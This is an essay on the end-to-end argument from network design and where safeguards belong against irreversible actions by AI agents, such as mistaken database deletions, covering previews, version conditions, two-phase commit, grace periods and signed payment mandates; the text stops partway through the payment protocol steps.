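# The end-to-end argument and where to place safeguards against irreversible agent actions

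## What does the end-to-end argument claim?

The end-to-end argument is a principle for deciding where a function belongs in a layered computer system. It holds that when a function needs the knowledge of the applications at the ends of the system, the layers between them cannot provide it completely. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) is the standard statement of the principle. Its examples come mostly from early computer networks, such as moving a file from one machine to another without damage. The same question of placement now arises for AI systems that delete databases, charge cards and send mail on people's behalf, since some of these actions cannot be undone. Protection against irreversible actions could sit in the system that carries out the action, in the software that drives the AI, or in both.

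Suppose a small company asks an AI system to clean up its cloud account. The system is an *agent*: a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. The model only produces text, but some of that text is requests, such as one to delete a database called "test-2". A program called the *agent runtime* runs the model in the loop, passes each request to a service and feeds the reply back. (Papers also call this program the harness, the host or the scaffold.) The *service* is the system whose state the action changes, which here is the provider that stores the database. The *tool contract* is what the service promises about the call: its effect, whether a client can repeat or undo it, and how a client can find out afterwards what happened. If the provider keeps deleted databases for seven days and restores them on request, somebody can fix a mistaken deletion in an afternoon. If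 the provider erases databases at once and holds no backup, the same request is an *irreversible action*, one whose effect nobody can undo with acceptable effort or expense under the tool contract in force.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare so far. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of 998,481 tool calls by the AI developer's customers, 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 calls. The figure is rough because Anthropic's own model classified the calls and the traffic came from one provider. About 80% of all calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, but we can't infer from this how well protected the irreversible calls were.

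Researchers have started to study placement one function at a time. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) examines how to keep an agent from performing the same action twice, and considers placing the remedy in the model, the harness or the tool contract. The 1984 paper offers a more general way to make such choices, and its examples are more careful than the slogans later drawn from it.

### Careful file transfer

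Saltzer and colleagues start from the boundary a network designer draws between the communication system and the programs that use it. Either side could detect damaged data, discard duplicates, encrypt, or confirm delivery. The two could also share a function, or each could do its own version. They argue that some of these functions can be implemented completely and correctly "only with the knowledge and help of the application" at the end points, so the communication system cannot offer them as features of its own. They add in parentheses that an incomplete version in the communication system may still be useful for performance.

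Their main example is a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. It takes five steps:

1. On A, the file transfer program asks the file system to read the file from disk, and receives it in blocks of a fixed size.
2. The program hands the data to the communication system, which splits it into packets.
3. The network moves the packets from A to B.
4. On B, a communication program takes the data out of the packets and hands it to the other half of the file transfer program.
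5. That half asks B's file system to write the data to disk.

A careful designer would worry about five threats. The disk at A may return wrong data, even if the data was written correctly. Software on either machine may make a mistake in buffering or copying. A processor or its memory may have a temporary fault while buffering or copying. The network may drop a packet, change bits in it or deliver it twice. Either machine may crash after completing an unknown amount of the job, perhaps all of it.

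One response is to strengthen every step with duplicate copies, timeouts, retries and crash recovery until each failure is rare enough. Saltzer and colleagues object that protecting against copying mistakes requires correct programs, which are hard to write, and that the programmer who writes the file transfer application does not write all the programs that must be correct. They also argue that if failures are already rare enough for the system to be usable, doing everything three times looks wasteful.

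The alternative adds a check at the end of the transfer. The file on A is stored with a checksum, a number computed from its contents and long enough that a damaged copy will almost never produce the same one. After B has written the file, the program there reads the copy back from B's disk, recomputes the checksum and sends it to A. The program at A compares it with the original checksum and declares the transfer committed if they match. Otherwise, it can restart the transfer. When failures are rare, the first try usually works, and two or more failures on one file suggest that some part of the system needs repair.

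Because this check reads from B's disk after the last step of the job, it covers the whole path, and the programmer does not need a complete list of what could go wrong along the way. A fault that nobody thought of shows up in the same way as a dropped packet.

Even if the network delivered every packet exactly once and intact, that would remove only one of the five threats. The disk at A could still return bad data, which the network would deliver to B unchanged. Software at B could still garble the file while writing it to disk, and either machine could still crash. The program therefore still needs its final comparison. Because the comparison and retry already ensure a correct result, a better network only makes retries less frequent.

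Saltzer and colleagues also describe a failure at M.I.T., where gateways, machines that pass packets from one network to the next, linked several local networks. The system checked a packet checksum on each hop between gateways because its designers thought the main danger was corruption during transmission. Application programmers knew about the checksum and assumed that the network was reliable. They didn't realize that nothing protected the data while it was in a gateway's memory. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it passed. Over time, programmers repeatedly sent many of an operating system's source files through that gateway, and some of the files were corrupted. Their owners had to compare them by hand with old printed listings.

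At that rate, a 10-megabyte set of files would pick up about ten swaps each time it passed through. The per-hop checksums all matched because the swaps happened after the check on one hop and before the next checksum was calculated, so that checksum covered bytes already in the wrong order. The partial check worked as designed but still did harm, because it gave programmers a reason to trust the whole path. The paper isn't about agents, but the same mistake is easy to make with them. A team whose runtime asks for approval before every deletion may never find out how its database provider handles deletions that arrive by another route.

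The pattern predates networks. According to Saltzer and colleagues, analysts in the 1950s who handled large numbers of magnetic tapes tried repeatedly to build a "reliable tape subsystem" but failed because of flaky drives, undependable operators and system crashes. Eventually each application had its own checks and recovery plan. *Two Perspectives on the End-to-End Principle*, an essay on the software engineering blog Made of Bugs, draws a pessimistic and an optimistic lesson from this. The pessimistic lesson is that correct parts do not guarantee a correct whole, so somebody always has to enforce the essential properties at the top. The optimistic one is that a designer can choose a few properties that matter, place them at the ends, and treat most of the remaining system as optimisation. On this reading, the ends resemble what security engineers call a trusted computing base, which they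 try to keep small because its bugs threaten the rest of the system.

### What is left for the lower layers

The argument still leaves a role for lower layers. Saltzer and colleagues consider a network that drops one message in a hundred. If the program sends the whole file and checks it only at the end, the chance of success falls exponentially with the length of the file. If losses are independent and every failure means sending the whole file again, a file sent as *n* messages arrives whole with probability 0.99ⁿ, and the expected number of attempts is 1/0.99ⁿ.

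For 100 packets, that gives a 37% chance of success and an average of about 2.7 attempts, which is tolerable. For 1,000 packets, the chance is about 0.004%, and the program would have to send the file about 23,000 times on average. The program is still correct, in that it never accepts a damaged file as a good one, but it needs too many attempts to be useful.

The network can fix this by resending each lost packet just once. A packet then fails to arrive only when both tries fail, which happens once in 10,000 cases. The one-in-a-hundred loss rate below comes from the paper, and the other figures are calculated from it.

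| Packets in the file | Help from the network | Packets lost for good | Chance that the file arrives whole | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 1 in 100 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | none | 1 in 100 | 0.004% | about 23,000 |
| 1,000 | one retry per packet | 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | two retries per packet | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 1.001 |

The first retry takes the program from hopeless to nearly ideal, but the second improves almost nothing, because the final check will catch the occasional failure anyway. Saltzer and colleagues therefore treat effort in the lower layers as a performance trade-off, and doubt that a negligible error rate is worth pursuing anywhere below the application. They also point out that many applications share a lower layer, so those that do not need a function still bear its overhead, and that the lower layer may have less information than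 the application and do the job less efficiently.

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" establishes where the final check belongs, but notes that the argument "does not tell us where to put the early checks". In the file transfer example, the network could retry individual packets, or the file transfer program could have B periodically compute a checksum over the part of the file it has so far, so that A can resend whatever arrived damaged. Someone who applies the argument to agents can use it to show that a safeguard in a certain place is incomplete, but needs further facts, about the resources the safeguard uses and how often it helps, to show that it is not worth having there.

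### Receipts and duplicate requests

The oldest use of the argument concerns acknowledgements. The ARPANET, the research network from which the Internet grew, returned a packet called "Request For Next Message" to the sender whenever it delivered a message. The packet helped control congestion inside the network, which at first accepted no further message to the same target until the packet for the previous one had come back. It was of little help to applications, because a sender usually needs to know whether the target acted on the message, not just whether the message reached the target machine. A great deal can go wrong between the two. Only the target application can supply the acknowledgement the sender needs, which Saltzer and colleagues render as "I did it" or "I didn't."

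The company with the cloud account could run into the same confusion. Suppose the provider answers a delete call with "accepted", queues the job and runs it a few minutes later. That answer confirms only that the provider received the request. To establish that the database is gone, the agent needs a reply or a record from the service after the deletion.

Saltzer and colleagues consider a way around this, in which the target machine, on accepting a message, also takes responsibility for ensuring that the application acts on it. This is enough for some applications, but not where the application may refuse the request or where one action should happen only if actions on other machines succeed. The second case requires a more elaborate procedure called two-phase commit. They also cite SWALLOW, a distributed storage system that sent no delivery acknowledgements. After a write, the sender needed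 to know that the data was safely stored, which only the higher levels of SWALLOW could confirm. After a read, the reply containing the value served as the acknowledgement. Omitting delivery acknowledgements halved the number of messages the system sent.

The argument also applies to duplicate messages. A network that retries after a timeout may deliver a message twice, and it could detect and discard the repeats. But applications produce duplicates too. A remote user who gets no response may start a second login. If an acknowledgement is late or lost, a program may treat the other machine as crashed and send its request again. The network handles these repeats as separate, valid messages, so it has no basis for discarding them. The application therefore has to detect its own duplicates, and the mechanism it uses to do so also handles those created by the network.

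An agent that gets no reply and charges the card again is in the same position as the puzzled user. The payment processor receives two valid requests, and nothing identifies the second as a repeat unless the agent or its runtime marked it. In SWALLOW, each write named an object and a version, which was enough to identify a repeated write. Many services now accept an idempotency key, an identifier that lets them perform a request at most once.

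### Finding the ends

The ends are fairly clear in these examples, but Saltzer and colleagues warn that they often are not. They call the argument a guideline and "not an absolute rule", and illustrate this with a network that carries speech in packets.

Correcting every bit error within the network makes a live conversation worse. The network has to request a new copy of each damaged packet and hold back later packets until it arrives, so the listener hears gaps and irregular delays. It is better to play the damaged packet or replace it with silence or a burst of noise. Speech has enough redundancy to remain intelligible, and if a word is lost, the two people can correct the error themselves by having the speaker repeat it.

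If the same network instead carries a voice message that the recipient will play back later, a short delay on the way to storage is acceptable, so the objection to retransmission disappears. Accuracy also becomes more valuable, since the recipient cannot ask for a repeat while listening. Reliability measures in the lower layers, a nuisance in the phone call, are therefore useful here. With a storage system at the receiving end, an end-to-end argument still applies, but to packet ordering and duplicate removal.

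Both cases use the same packets and wires, but they differ in who can tell whether the job went well, and when. An *end* is a party or program whose knowledge is needed to decide whether a function has worked correctly. It need not be the last machine on the line. In the phone call, the ends are the two people, who would not appear in a diagram of the network.

Functions need to be identified as carefully as ends, because functions that look alike may serve different requirements. Encryption between applications protects a message and lets the receiver check its authenticity. The paper allows that a network might also encrypt all traffic to stop a misbehaving user or program from leaking data.

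### The narrow and the broad version

People often cite the end-to-end argument for the stronger view that lower layers should be as simple as possible and leave anything complex to the edges. The popular summary is "keep the network dumb". In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, one of the few papers to apply the argument to AI agents, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) consider this summary less nuanced than the actual claim.

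In *Generative End Hosts vs. Generative Networks?* (2010), the legal scholar Barbara van Schewick traces the confusion to two principles that share one name. What she calls the narrow version comes from the 1984 paper and says to put a function in a lower layer only if that layer can implement it completely and correctly, though it allows incomplete versions that improve performance. The broad version comes from later work by the same three authors, and she quotes it from a 1998 comment by Reed, Saltzer and Clark, *Active Networking and End-To-End Arguments*. It says a function belongs in a network layer only if the layer can implement it completely and all clients of that layer need it. She notes that the authors never drew attention to the change. A memo by the Internet's Network Working Group also describes how the original claim, about needing knowledge held at the end points, evolved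 into a broad architectural statement.

The narrow version allows a layer to include a function that it can perform perfectly well but that only some of its clients want, while the broad version rules this out for reasons that have little to do with correctness. Reed and colleagues argue that complex functions in a shared layer tune it for today's uses and make it harder to support uses that nobody has thought of yet. They say that if the Internet's designers had optimised it for telephone-style circuits, it would never have allowed the experiments that led to the World Wide Web. This argument is about flexibility and innovation, so one can reject it and still accept everything in the file transfer example.

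Even the broad version claims less than the slogan. In *Do we need a new generativity principle?* (2010), van Schewick writes that the broad version does not require the network to be simple or "stupid", and that it allows security functions in the network when the end hosts cannot perform them completely alone. If only the network can identify and stop a flood of hostile traffic, it may do so. But the slogan does have some basis in the sources, since Reed and colleagues wrote in 1998, with evident sympathy, that the idea of "stupid networks" had not yet had its full run.

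They also write in their comment that end-to-end arguments suggest "who should provide the code, not which box it should run on". In the company's case, the provider's machines could enforce a rule against deleting the production database, while the company decides which database the rule covers. Whether a safeguard should run in the service or in the runtime is therefore a separate question from whose knowledge goes into it, and the 1984 argument mainly addresses the second question.

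The other point is an exception involving Kerberos, a system for proving identity over a network. Kerberos originally left application programmers to guard against replays, in which somebody resends an old message. Few of them understood how to do this correctly, so version 5 moved the function into the programming interface that all of them used. The applications could in principle have done the job, but Reed and colleagues accept that they did it badly as a reason to move it. They also remark on how few such exceptions twenty years had produced.

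The narrow version matters more for irreversible actions, because the first thing to establish about any safeguard is whether it can be complete where someone proposes to put it. The broad version becomes relevant when a service has many kinds of client. For example, a provider that keeps every deleted database for seven days helps a company whose agent deleted the wrong one, but creates a problem for a customer that has promised to erase personal data the same day.

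## What changes when a failed action cannot be retried?

The file transfer program can wait until the end to check the file because a failed attempt wastes only time. If the checksums differ, it can attempt what Saltzer and colleagues call "a retry from the beginning". This works because A still has the original and B can discard the damaged copy.

Now suppose the company wants to delete "test-2", but the agent deletes "orders-2" by mistake and the provider erases databases immediately. The runtime can check the result by requesting a list of the remaining databases from the provider, much as B reads the file back from its disk. The list correctly shows that the wrong database is gone, but the runtime can't repair the error because no original is left to start again from. A second request with the right name would delete "test-2" without bringing back the orders.

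Most of the other examples in the 1984 paper also depend on being able to fix a failure afterward. If a telephone exchange loses a call, the caller dials again. An airline booking clerk keeps trying until the system confirms or refuses a reservation. A bank's audits find a withdrawal from the wrong account after the fact, but the bank can post a correcting entry. Secrecy is different because nobody can recall leaked data, so the network-wide encryption that the paper allows has to prevent the leak.

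Database researchers were working on the same problem at the time. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) describes transactions, groups of actions that either all take effect or all leave no trace. He separates actions that a system can undo from "real" actions that nobody can undo, such as those involving cash dispensers and aeroplane wings. A system has to hold back a real action until the transaction *commits*. For a single action, the commit is the moment it takes effect in the service.

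Until an action changes the external system, check-and-retry works as it does for files. According to *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from faults, resending a request is safe before that change. More elaborate recovery at that stage adds overhead without making the agent more reliable.

For an irreversible action, the end-to-end check has to happen while somebody can still act on its result. A designer can show the effect before the commit, split the request into prepare and commit steps, or have the service wait before making the effect final.

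### Preview, then apply

A preview tells the caller what a request would do. For the company's deletion, it could work like this:

1. The runtime sends the deletion to the provider with a flag that asks for a preview.
2. The provider works out the effect without carrying it out. It returns the names of the databases it would delete, with their size and last use.
3. A person or program that knows the purpose of the task compares this list with what the company wanted.
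4. If the two agree, the runtime sends a second request that refers to the preview.
5. The provider performs exactly the deletion it previewed, or refuses.

Terraform, a program for managing cloud resources, works this way. Its "plan" command lists what Terraform would add, change and destroy, and can save the list to a file. A tutorial by HashiCorp, Terraform's maker, then gives the command that will "perform exactly these actions".

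The service must compute the preview from its real state without changing anything, which is harder than it looks. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), which sorts agents' tools by how far somebody can reverse their effects, warns that a database command beginning with SELECT, the keyword for reading data, may still change data through the functions it calls.

The caller makes the comparison in step 3, which is the end-to-end check done before the action instead of after it. The provider can work out that a request would delete "orders-2", but only the company knows that it meant to delete "test-2". If the runtime approves every preview automatically, the preview adds a delay without checking anything.

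### When the preview is out of date

The database can change between the preview and the deletion. Suppose the provider gives each database a version number that goes up with every change, and the following happens one morning:

| Time | Event | Version of "test-2" |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The runtime requests a preview, which shows only test data | 41 |
| 10:05 | A colleague who needs space moves customer orders into "test-2" | 42 |
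| 10:20 | The company's owner reads the preview and approves the deletion | 42 |
| 10:21 | The runtime sends the deletion | 42 |

The preview was accurate at 10:00 and the owner read it correctly, but the orders were added afterward, so an ordinary deletion at 10:21 would destroy them. To prevent this, the runtime can tell the provider to delete only if the version is still 41. The provider refuses because the version is now 42. The runtime then requests a new preview, and this time the owner sees the orders.

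The provider has to compare the versions and delete the database in a single step that no other change can interrupt. If the runtime looks up the version itself and then sends an ordinary deletion, a colleague can still make a change between the two steps. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, forced changes into this gap in a test database. With a separate check before the write, 45.5% of trials ended in an unsafe write, the same as with no check. With the version condition inside the write, none of 3,520 trials did. Because the changes were deliberate, the figures don't measure how often such a race happens in practice.

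The version number should also come from the runtime's record of what it read. When Zheng and colleagues used the number the model wrote into its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, nearly all from the small model Phi-4-mini. That model often wrote a different number from the one it had seen, and sometimes that number happened to match the new version. With the runtime's number, there were no unsafe writes.

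Web services already have a standard form for such conditions. A server tags each version of a resource, and the client sends the tag back in an If-Match header. *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)* (Fielding and Reschke, 2014) describes conditional changes and deletions as a remedy for the "lost update" problem, in which one client overwrites another's work. Callers can't assume that a server supports this. In a mailing-list exchange about the current version of the standard, Thomson (2025) appeared to agree that servers don't have to handle If-Match.

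*HTTP Profile for Conditional Updates to Shared Resource State (Agentic State Transfer)* (Jurkovikj, 2026), an individual draft and not a standard, proposes a stricter rule, under which the server must refuse any protected change that arrives without a version condition. The protection would have to cover every route by which the data can change, including administrators' tools and scheduled jobs. After a refusal, the client must look at the current state and reconsider, not just put the new version tag into the old request and resend it. A model that treats the refusal as a formatting error could easily make that mistake. The draft also covers services that answer "accepted" and do the work later. A check at the time of the answer doesn't protect the later commit, so the server has to reserve the version or compare versions again when it acts.

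A saved Terraform plan has a similar condition. The plan file contains the serial number of the state record it was based on, and Terraform refuses to apply the plan if the latest record has a different number, according to a reply to kansberry's *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* on HashiCorp's forum. But this check compares Terraform's own records, so it can miss a change that somebody makes by hand in the provider's control panel.

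Version conditions also stop actions that are still safe. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, the version condition blocked 80% of actions after harmless changes. A condition that named the relevant facts, such as "only if the database holds no customer data", blocked none of them. However, that kind of condition covers only the facts somebody thought to include, and it let through all five hazards that Zheng and colleagues had left out. The version condition seems the safer default for an irreversible action, because a needless refusal only requires another preview, while a missed change can destroy the database.

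Human approval widens the gap between checking an action and carrying it out, since people can take hours to answer. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of a request that waits for approval while another request uses up the rest of a team's budget. Its remedy is to check the budget again when the approval arrives. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes approvals that can be used only once, and only if the state has not changed since approval. If a company approves an invoice and then blocks the vendor, the old approval no longer authorises the payment.

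### Prepare, then commit

Some tasks involve several services, and a preview from each does not ensure that all of them will go through. Suppose the company is moving its orders to a new provider and wants the old copy erased only if the new provider has stored the data. *Two-phase commit* handles this with a coordinator, which could be part of the runtime:

1. The coordinator asks each service to prepare.
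2. Each service checks that it can do its part, reserves what it needs, saves a record of this, and answers yes or no. After answering yes, it may no longer back out on its own.
3. If every service answers yes, the coordinator records a decision to commit and sends it to all of them. If one answers no or does not answer in time, the coordinator tells all of them to abort.
4. Each service carries out the decision and confirms it.

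Gray compares two-phase commit to a wedding, where the minister asks both partners and pronounces them married only after each has said "I do". Saltzer and colleagues call the protocol "a sophisticated end-to-end acknowledgement". The answers come from the applications that will do the work, and the protocol stays correct even if the network loses, reorders or duplicates messages.

Two-phase commit requires each service to have a separate prepare operation and to honor a yes answer even if it crashes before the decision arrives. The coordinator must save its decision and deliver it to every service, because a service that has answered yes must hold its reservation until it receives that decision. Gray notes that transactions at the banks and airlines of his day lasted a second or two, and that the methods of the time did not suit transactions that lasted days. Waiting an afternoon for an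 approval causes the same problem.

A yes in step 2 means that a service can do what the coordinator asked, not that the company wants it done. Both providers would answer yes to a request that erased the wrong database. During the pause before step 3, a person or program can catch such mistakes by comparing the prepared actions with the task. *Cordon* (Chen, 2026) and *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) propose agent runtimes that create such a pause by holding back irreversible effects until the whole task is ready.

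### Wait before making it final

A *grace period* is a fixed time after a request during which the service can still cancel or undo the action. For a deletion, it could run as follows:

1. The runtime requests the deletion.
2. The provider takes the database offline but keeps the data, and replies with the time at which it will erase it. (The cloud host Railway uses a period of 48 hours.)
3. Before that time, the company checks that the right database has gone and that everything else still works.
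4. If something is wrong, the company asks the provider to restore the database. Otherwise, the provider erases it when the period ends.

The irreversible step now comes at the end of the period, so the check can again follow the action, as it does in the file transfer, and there is a remedy if the check fails.

If the database is going to be erased in two days, taking it offline at once gives the company as much time to object as leaving it running, but customers' orders start to fail, so somebody notices. An email, however, can't be retrieved once it reaches its recipient, so the mail server has to delay sending it.

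A service can undo an action only if it has saved the information needed to reverse it. *CoAgent* (2026), which coordinates several agents working on the same systems, has every tool save this information immediately before it acts. Before deleting a database, for example, a tool copies its structure and rows, because they can't be rebuilt afterwards without that copy. *CoAgent* lists external mail and payments as operations that cannot be undone at all.

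The caller has to check for mistakes before the forty-eight hours run out, so the period does not help with a mistake that the company finds in its monthly accounts.

### What counts as an undo?

In automated planning, according to *POLAR* (2026), an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. According to Waghmare and Sufi, exact restoration requires that somebody recorded the earlier state in full, that the party that acted already has the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help, and that nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

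Two providers can accept the same delete call but differ in how the deletion can be reversed. One may keep a copy that any customer can restore for seven days, while the other keeps a copy that only its support staff can reach. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, therefore treat reversibility as a capability the provider must declare. A runtime should not infer it from a successful delete call.

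An action can also become irreversible just because time passes, as a deletion at the first provider does on the eighth day. Even while a copy exists, restoring it may do new damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file after an agent's edit, they recovered the original text but lost the work another writer had since added. Merging the two sets of changes worked when they were in separate paragraphs, but left the conflict unresolved when they overlapped.

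Waghmare and Sufi's own labels show how hard these judgements are. They put 115 of 536 tools in the most severe of their five classes. When Sufi re-rated a sample of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original labels, and 67 were more severe. This suggests that a runtime shouldn't rely heavily on a single label, although the comparison isn't a test of accuracy.

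When nobody can undo a committed action, a further action may still repair some of the damage. Gray calls this a compensating transaction and gives the example of making an additional payment to someone who was underpaid. He likens it to bookkeeping, where an accountant who finds an error adds a correcting entry and leaves the old one in place. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) applied the idea to long tasks made of many transactions. Either all the transactions complete, or compensating transactions amend the completed part.

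Such repairs can come close to an undo or fall well short of it. A refund returns the customer's money but doesn't reverse a rent payment that bounced in the meantime. A correction email reaches someone who has already read the first one. Zhu and colleagues write that compensation can repair some state without erasing the fact that the original action occurred. The compensating action can also fail, or leave the caller unsure whether it worked. A runtime that treats refunds as undos will let agents charge cards with too little checking.

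### What a missed mistake costs

In the file transfer, partial checks only reduce the number of retries, because the final check catches what they miss. When an action is irreversible and has no grace period, nothing done after the commit can remedy a mistake that the earlier checks missed, so each mistake those checks catch is a loss prevented. This argument about irreversible actions is not in Saltzer and colleagues' paper, and neither is the calculation below, which illustrates it with invented figures.

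Let *n* be the number of irreversible actions, *p* the share that are mistaken, and *m* the share of those mistakes that the checks miss. Then:

expected losses = *n* × *p* × *m*

If an agent makes 1,000 deletions, 0.5% of them are mistaken, and the checks miss 20% of the mistakes, the company should expect 1,000 × 0.005 × 0.2 = 1 loss. The table shows what happens as the checks improve. Its last column assumes the mistakes are independent.

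| Share of mistakes missed | Expected losses in 1,000 deletions | Chance of at least one loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no check) | 5 | 99% |
| 20% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 5% | 0.25 | 22% |

When a failed action cannot be retried, halving the share of missed mistakes always halves the losses, whereas a second retry per packet was hardly worth having in the file transfer. A check in the runtime or the service can therefore be worth adding even if it is incomplete, and a second check helps further if it catches mistakes that the first one misses. The end-to-end argument still limits what these checks can catch, since a layer without information about which database the company meant will always miss some mistakes. The method for placing safeguards on agents in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) similarly treats difficulty of reversal as a reason to intervene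 before an action runs.

The formula treats all losses as equal, but one production database may be worth more than 999 test databases. A company would therefore do better to estimate *p* and *m* separately for the deletions it fears most. The sources contain no good figures for either. Gray estimated that even on a perfect computer system, at least one transaction in 100 would fail because of a data-entry or authorisation error, but that figure doesn't cover the dangerous transactions, which are the ones that go through.

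Adding a check can also change how often mistakes occur. At M.I.T., programmers trusted an unsafe path because there was a checksum between gateways. Suppose a team becomes less careful because its runtime asks for approval, and mistaken deletions rise from 0.5% to 2.5%. A check that catches 80% of them still leaves five losses per 1,000 deletions, as many as before the team added it.

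## Which are the ends when an agent acts for a person?

To stop a mistaken deletion before it commits, somebody has to know what the company wanted and what the request would do. Whoever knows this is an end, and the ends are harder to identify here than in a file transfer or a phone call. For an agent, there are at least three plausible answers. The 1984 paper predates agents, so each answer extends its argument beyond what it claimed.

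### Three candidates

In the interpretation closest to the original, the runtime and the service are the ends, with the network between them. Safeguards are then placed as in the 1984 paper. The network's delivery guarantees only save time, and the runtime marks repeated requests so that the service can recognise them. After an action, the runtime performs a *read-back*, a query to check whether the action took effect.

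These measures help against lost and repeated messages, but not when the model's request is wrong. The file transfer program could check the copy against the original, but the runtime can't check the request against what the owner wanted, because the request is all it has. If the model wrote "orders-2" where the owner meant "test-2", the runtime's and the provider's records of the deletion can match in every detail even though the wrong item was deleted.

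Alternatively, the ends are the person and the state of the service, and the model and the runtime are both in the middle. Any check by the runtime is then partial, like a packet retry. A rule that blocks suspicious deletions leaves fewer mistakes for the person to catch, but only comparing what the person wants with the service's actual state can establish that an action is right. A designer who accepts this view would show the person the provider's preview with as little rewriting by the model as possible.

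This describes the company's problem better, but the comparison is hard to carry out. A network should deliver exactly the bits it received, so a checksum can be used to check whether it did. An agent should turn a loosely worded wish into an exact command. The two never match, so somebody has to judge whether the command is a fair version of the wish. The obvious judge is the owner, but they may have handed over the job because they don't remember what is in the account. If they have to study every action, the agent saves little work. The service's state also leaves out some of what matters. After an agent mails a contract to the wrong person, the mail server's records are still correct.

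That example suggests a third pair of ends, the person and whoever the action affects. The recipient of an email knows things that no mail server can determine, such as that this address belongs to a different Anna Schmidt, so neither the service nor the runtime can complete the check without the recipient. The agent could first send a short message asking Anna which company she works for, and send the contract only after she answers.

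But it is often impossible or unwise to ask the people an action affects. A deletion may affect thousands of customers, too many for the company to consult one by one. Some of the people affected have interests of their own, so an employee shouldn't get a veto over their dismissal letter. Asking can also cause the harm, since a message asking whether somebody wants to hear about a merger discloses the merger.

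### Five functions

The ends can also differ by function. "Protection against irreversible actions" covers at least five functions, each of which needs different knowledge.

| Function | Knowledge it needs | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The action is wanted | The purpose of the task and what the person would accept | The person. The model has only what the person wrote and what it can find out |
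| Its target and extent are what the person believes | What the person has in mind, and what the request would really touch | The person holds the belief, and the service holds the facts |
| It happens once | Whether a second request is a repeat or a new wish, and whether the first one took effect | The caller (the person or the runtime) knows the first part, and the service knows the second |
| It can be undone | Which copies exist, for how long and who can restore them, and whether anyone outside has acted on the change | The service for its own data, and the people affected for the rest |
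| Its outcome is known | Whether the action committed and what changed | The service for its own state, and the people affected for later consequences |

Only the person knows whether an action is wanted, and the service is the main authority on what it has done and what it can reverse. Acting on the right target and acting only once require both kinds of knowledge, so a safeguard that sits entirely in the service or entirely in the runtime can't fully ensure either.

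Saltzer and colleagues list a "joint venture" among the ways to build a function, but cooperation was easier in their main example, where one programmer could write both halves of the program. The company and its cloud provider are separate organisations that share no program, so they can cooperate only through the tool contract. If the contract has no preview and no way to set conditions, the company can't add them itself.

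### One request, five answers

Suppose the owner tells the agent to "clean up the old staging volume". Staging is a copy of a system that a company uses for tests before it changes the live one, and a volume is a disk rented from the provider. The account holds two volumes that fit the description:

| Volume | Size | Last written | Attached to |
|---|---|---|---|
| "staging-2024" | 40 GB | seven months ago | nothing |
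| "staging" | 200 GB | four minutes ago | the test server and the live shop |

The owner has forgotten about "staging-2024" and means "staging", which they call old because they plan to retire the test server. They don't know that a colleague moved the live shop's product photos there in the spring.

"Clean up" could mean erasing the whole volume or clearing some old files from it. The provider can't tell which the owner wants and would carry out either request. The model can guess or ask the owner.

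The worst potential mistake concerns the target. The owner believes that "staging" holds only test data. The provider can see that the live shop is attached, but doesn't know that this would surprise anyone. They can discover the mistake only by combining what each knows, for example through a preview that shows the owner the attached servers and the time of the last write. Choosing the volume that looks oldest would have spared the shop, but only by luck, and it would have deleted something the owner had never mentioned.

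Suppose the agent deletes "staging-2024" and the provider's reply gets lost. If the agent sends the same request again with the volume's permanent identifier, the provider finds nothing left to delete. If the agent instead starts over from its plan to "delete the oldest staging volume", it will ask the provider to delete "staging", which is now the oldest. The provider will see a valid new request, because only the caller knows it was supposed to be a repeat.

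Whether somebody can undo the deletion depends on what the provider keeps. The owner may remember restoring a database last year and assume that volumes work the same way. Even a perfect restoration two days later won't recover the orders the shop lost while its pictures were missing, and the provider has no record of those orders.

Finally, the model reports that it has cleaned up the volume. The model wrote this after reading the provider's reply, which may have confirmed only that the request arrived. Saltzer and colleagues trace their doubts about such messages to an early time-sharing system at M.I.T., which printed "wait" on the terminal whenever a user entered a command. The message reassured users while crashes were frequent, but it didn't show whether the command had worked. The owner needs to check both the provider's own record of the deletion and the shop itself.

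### A signature that passes over the agent

For the person and the service to cooperate, either the person has to see the action's effect, as in a preview, or the service has to learn the person's intent. The agent usually relays both and can get either wrong. A digital signature solves part of this problem and comes closest to an end-to-end check that bypasses the agent. The signature is a value computed from a text and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the text hasn't changed since it was signed. If the person signs the exact terms of an action and the service verifies the signature before acting, the agent can't alter the terms unnoticed.

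Payments are where companies have taken the idea furthest. Merchants, card issuers and card networks don't routinely exchange what a consumer has authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, an industry body for card payment standards, is developing a way for them to get that information. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) puts the authorisation into signed documents called *mandates*. As AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes it, a purchase with the buyer present works like this:

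1. The agent puts together a cart, and the merchant signs the resulting checkout, which fixes the items and the price.
2. The agent drafts two mandates. The *checkout mandate* authorises the purchase and is for the merchant. The *payment mandate* authorises the payment and is for the *credential provider*, the party that supplies the card or account details. Both contain a hash, a short fingerprint, of the merchant's signed checkout.
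3. A *trusted surface*, a screen whose software must not use a language model, shows the terms to the buyer, obtains consent and creates the signed mandates.
4. The credential provider verifies the payment mandate and releases a payment credential.
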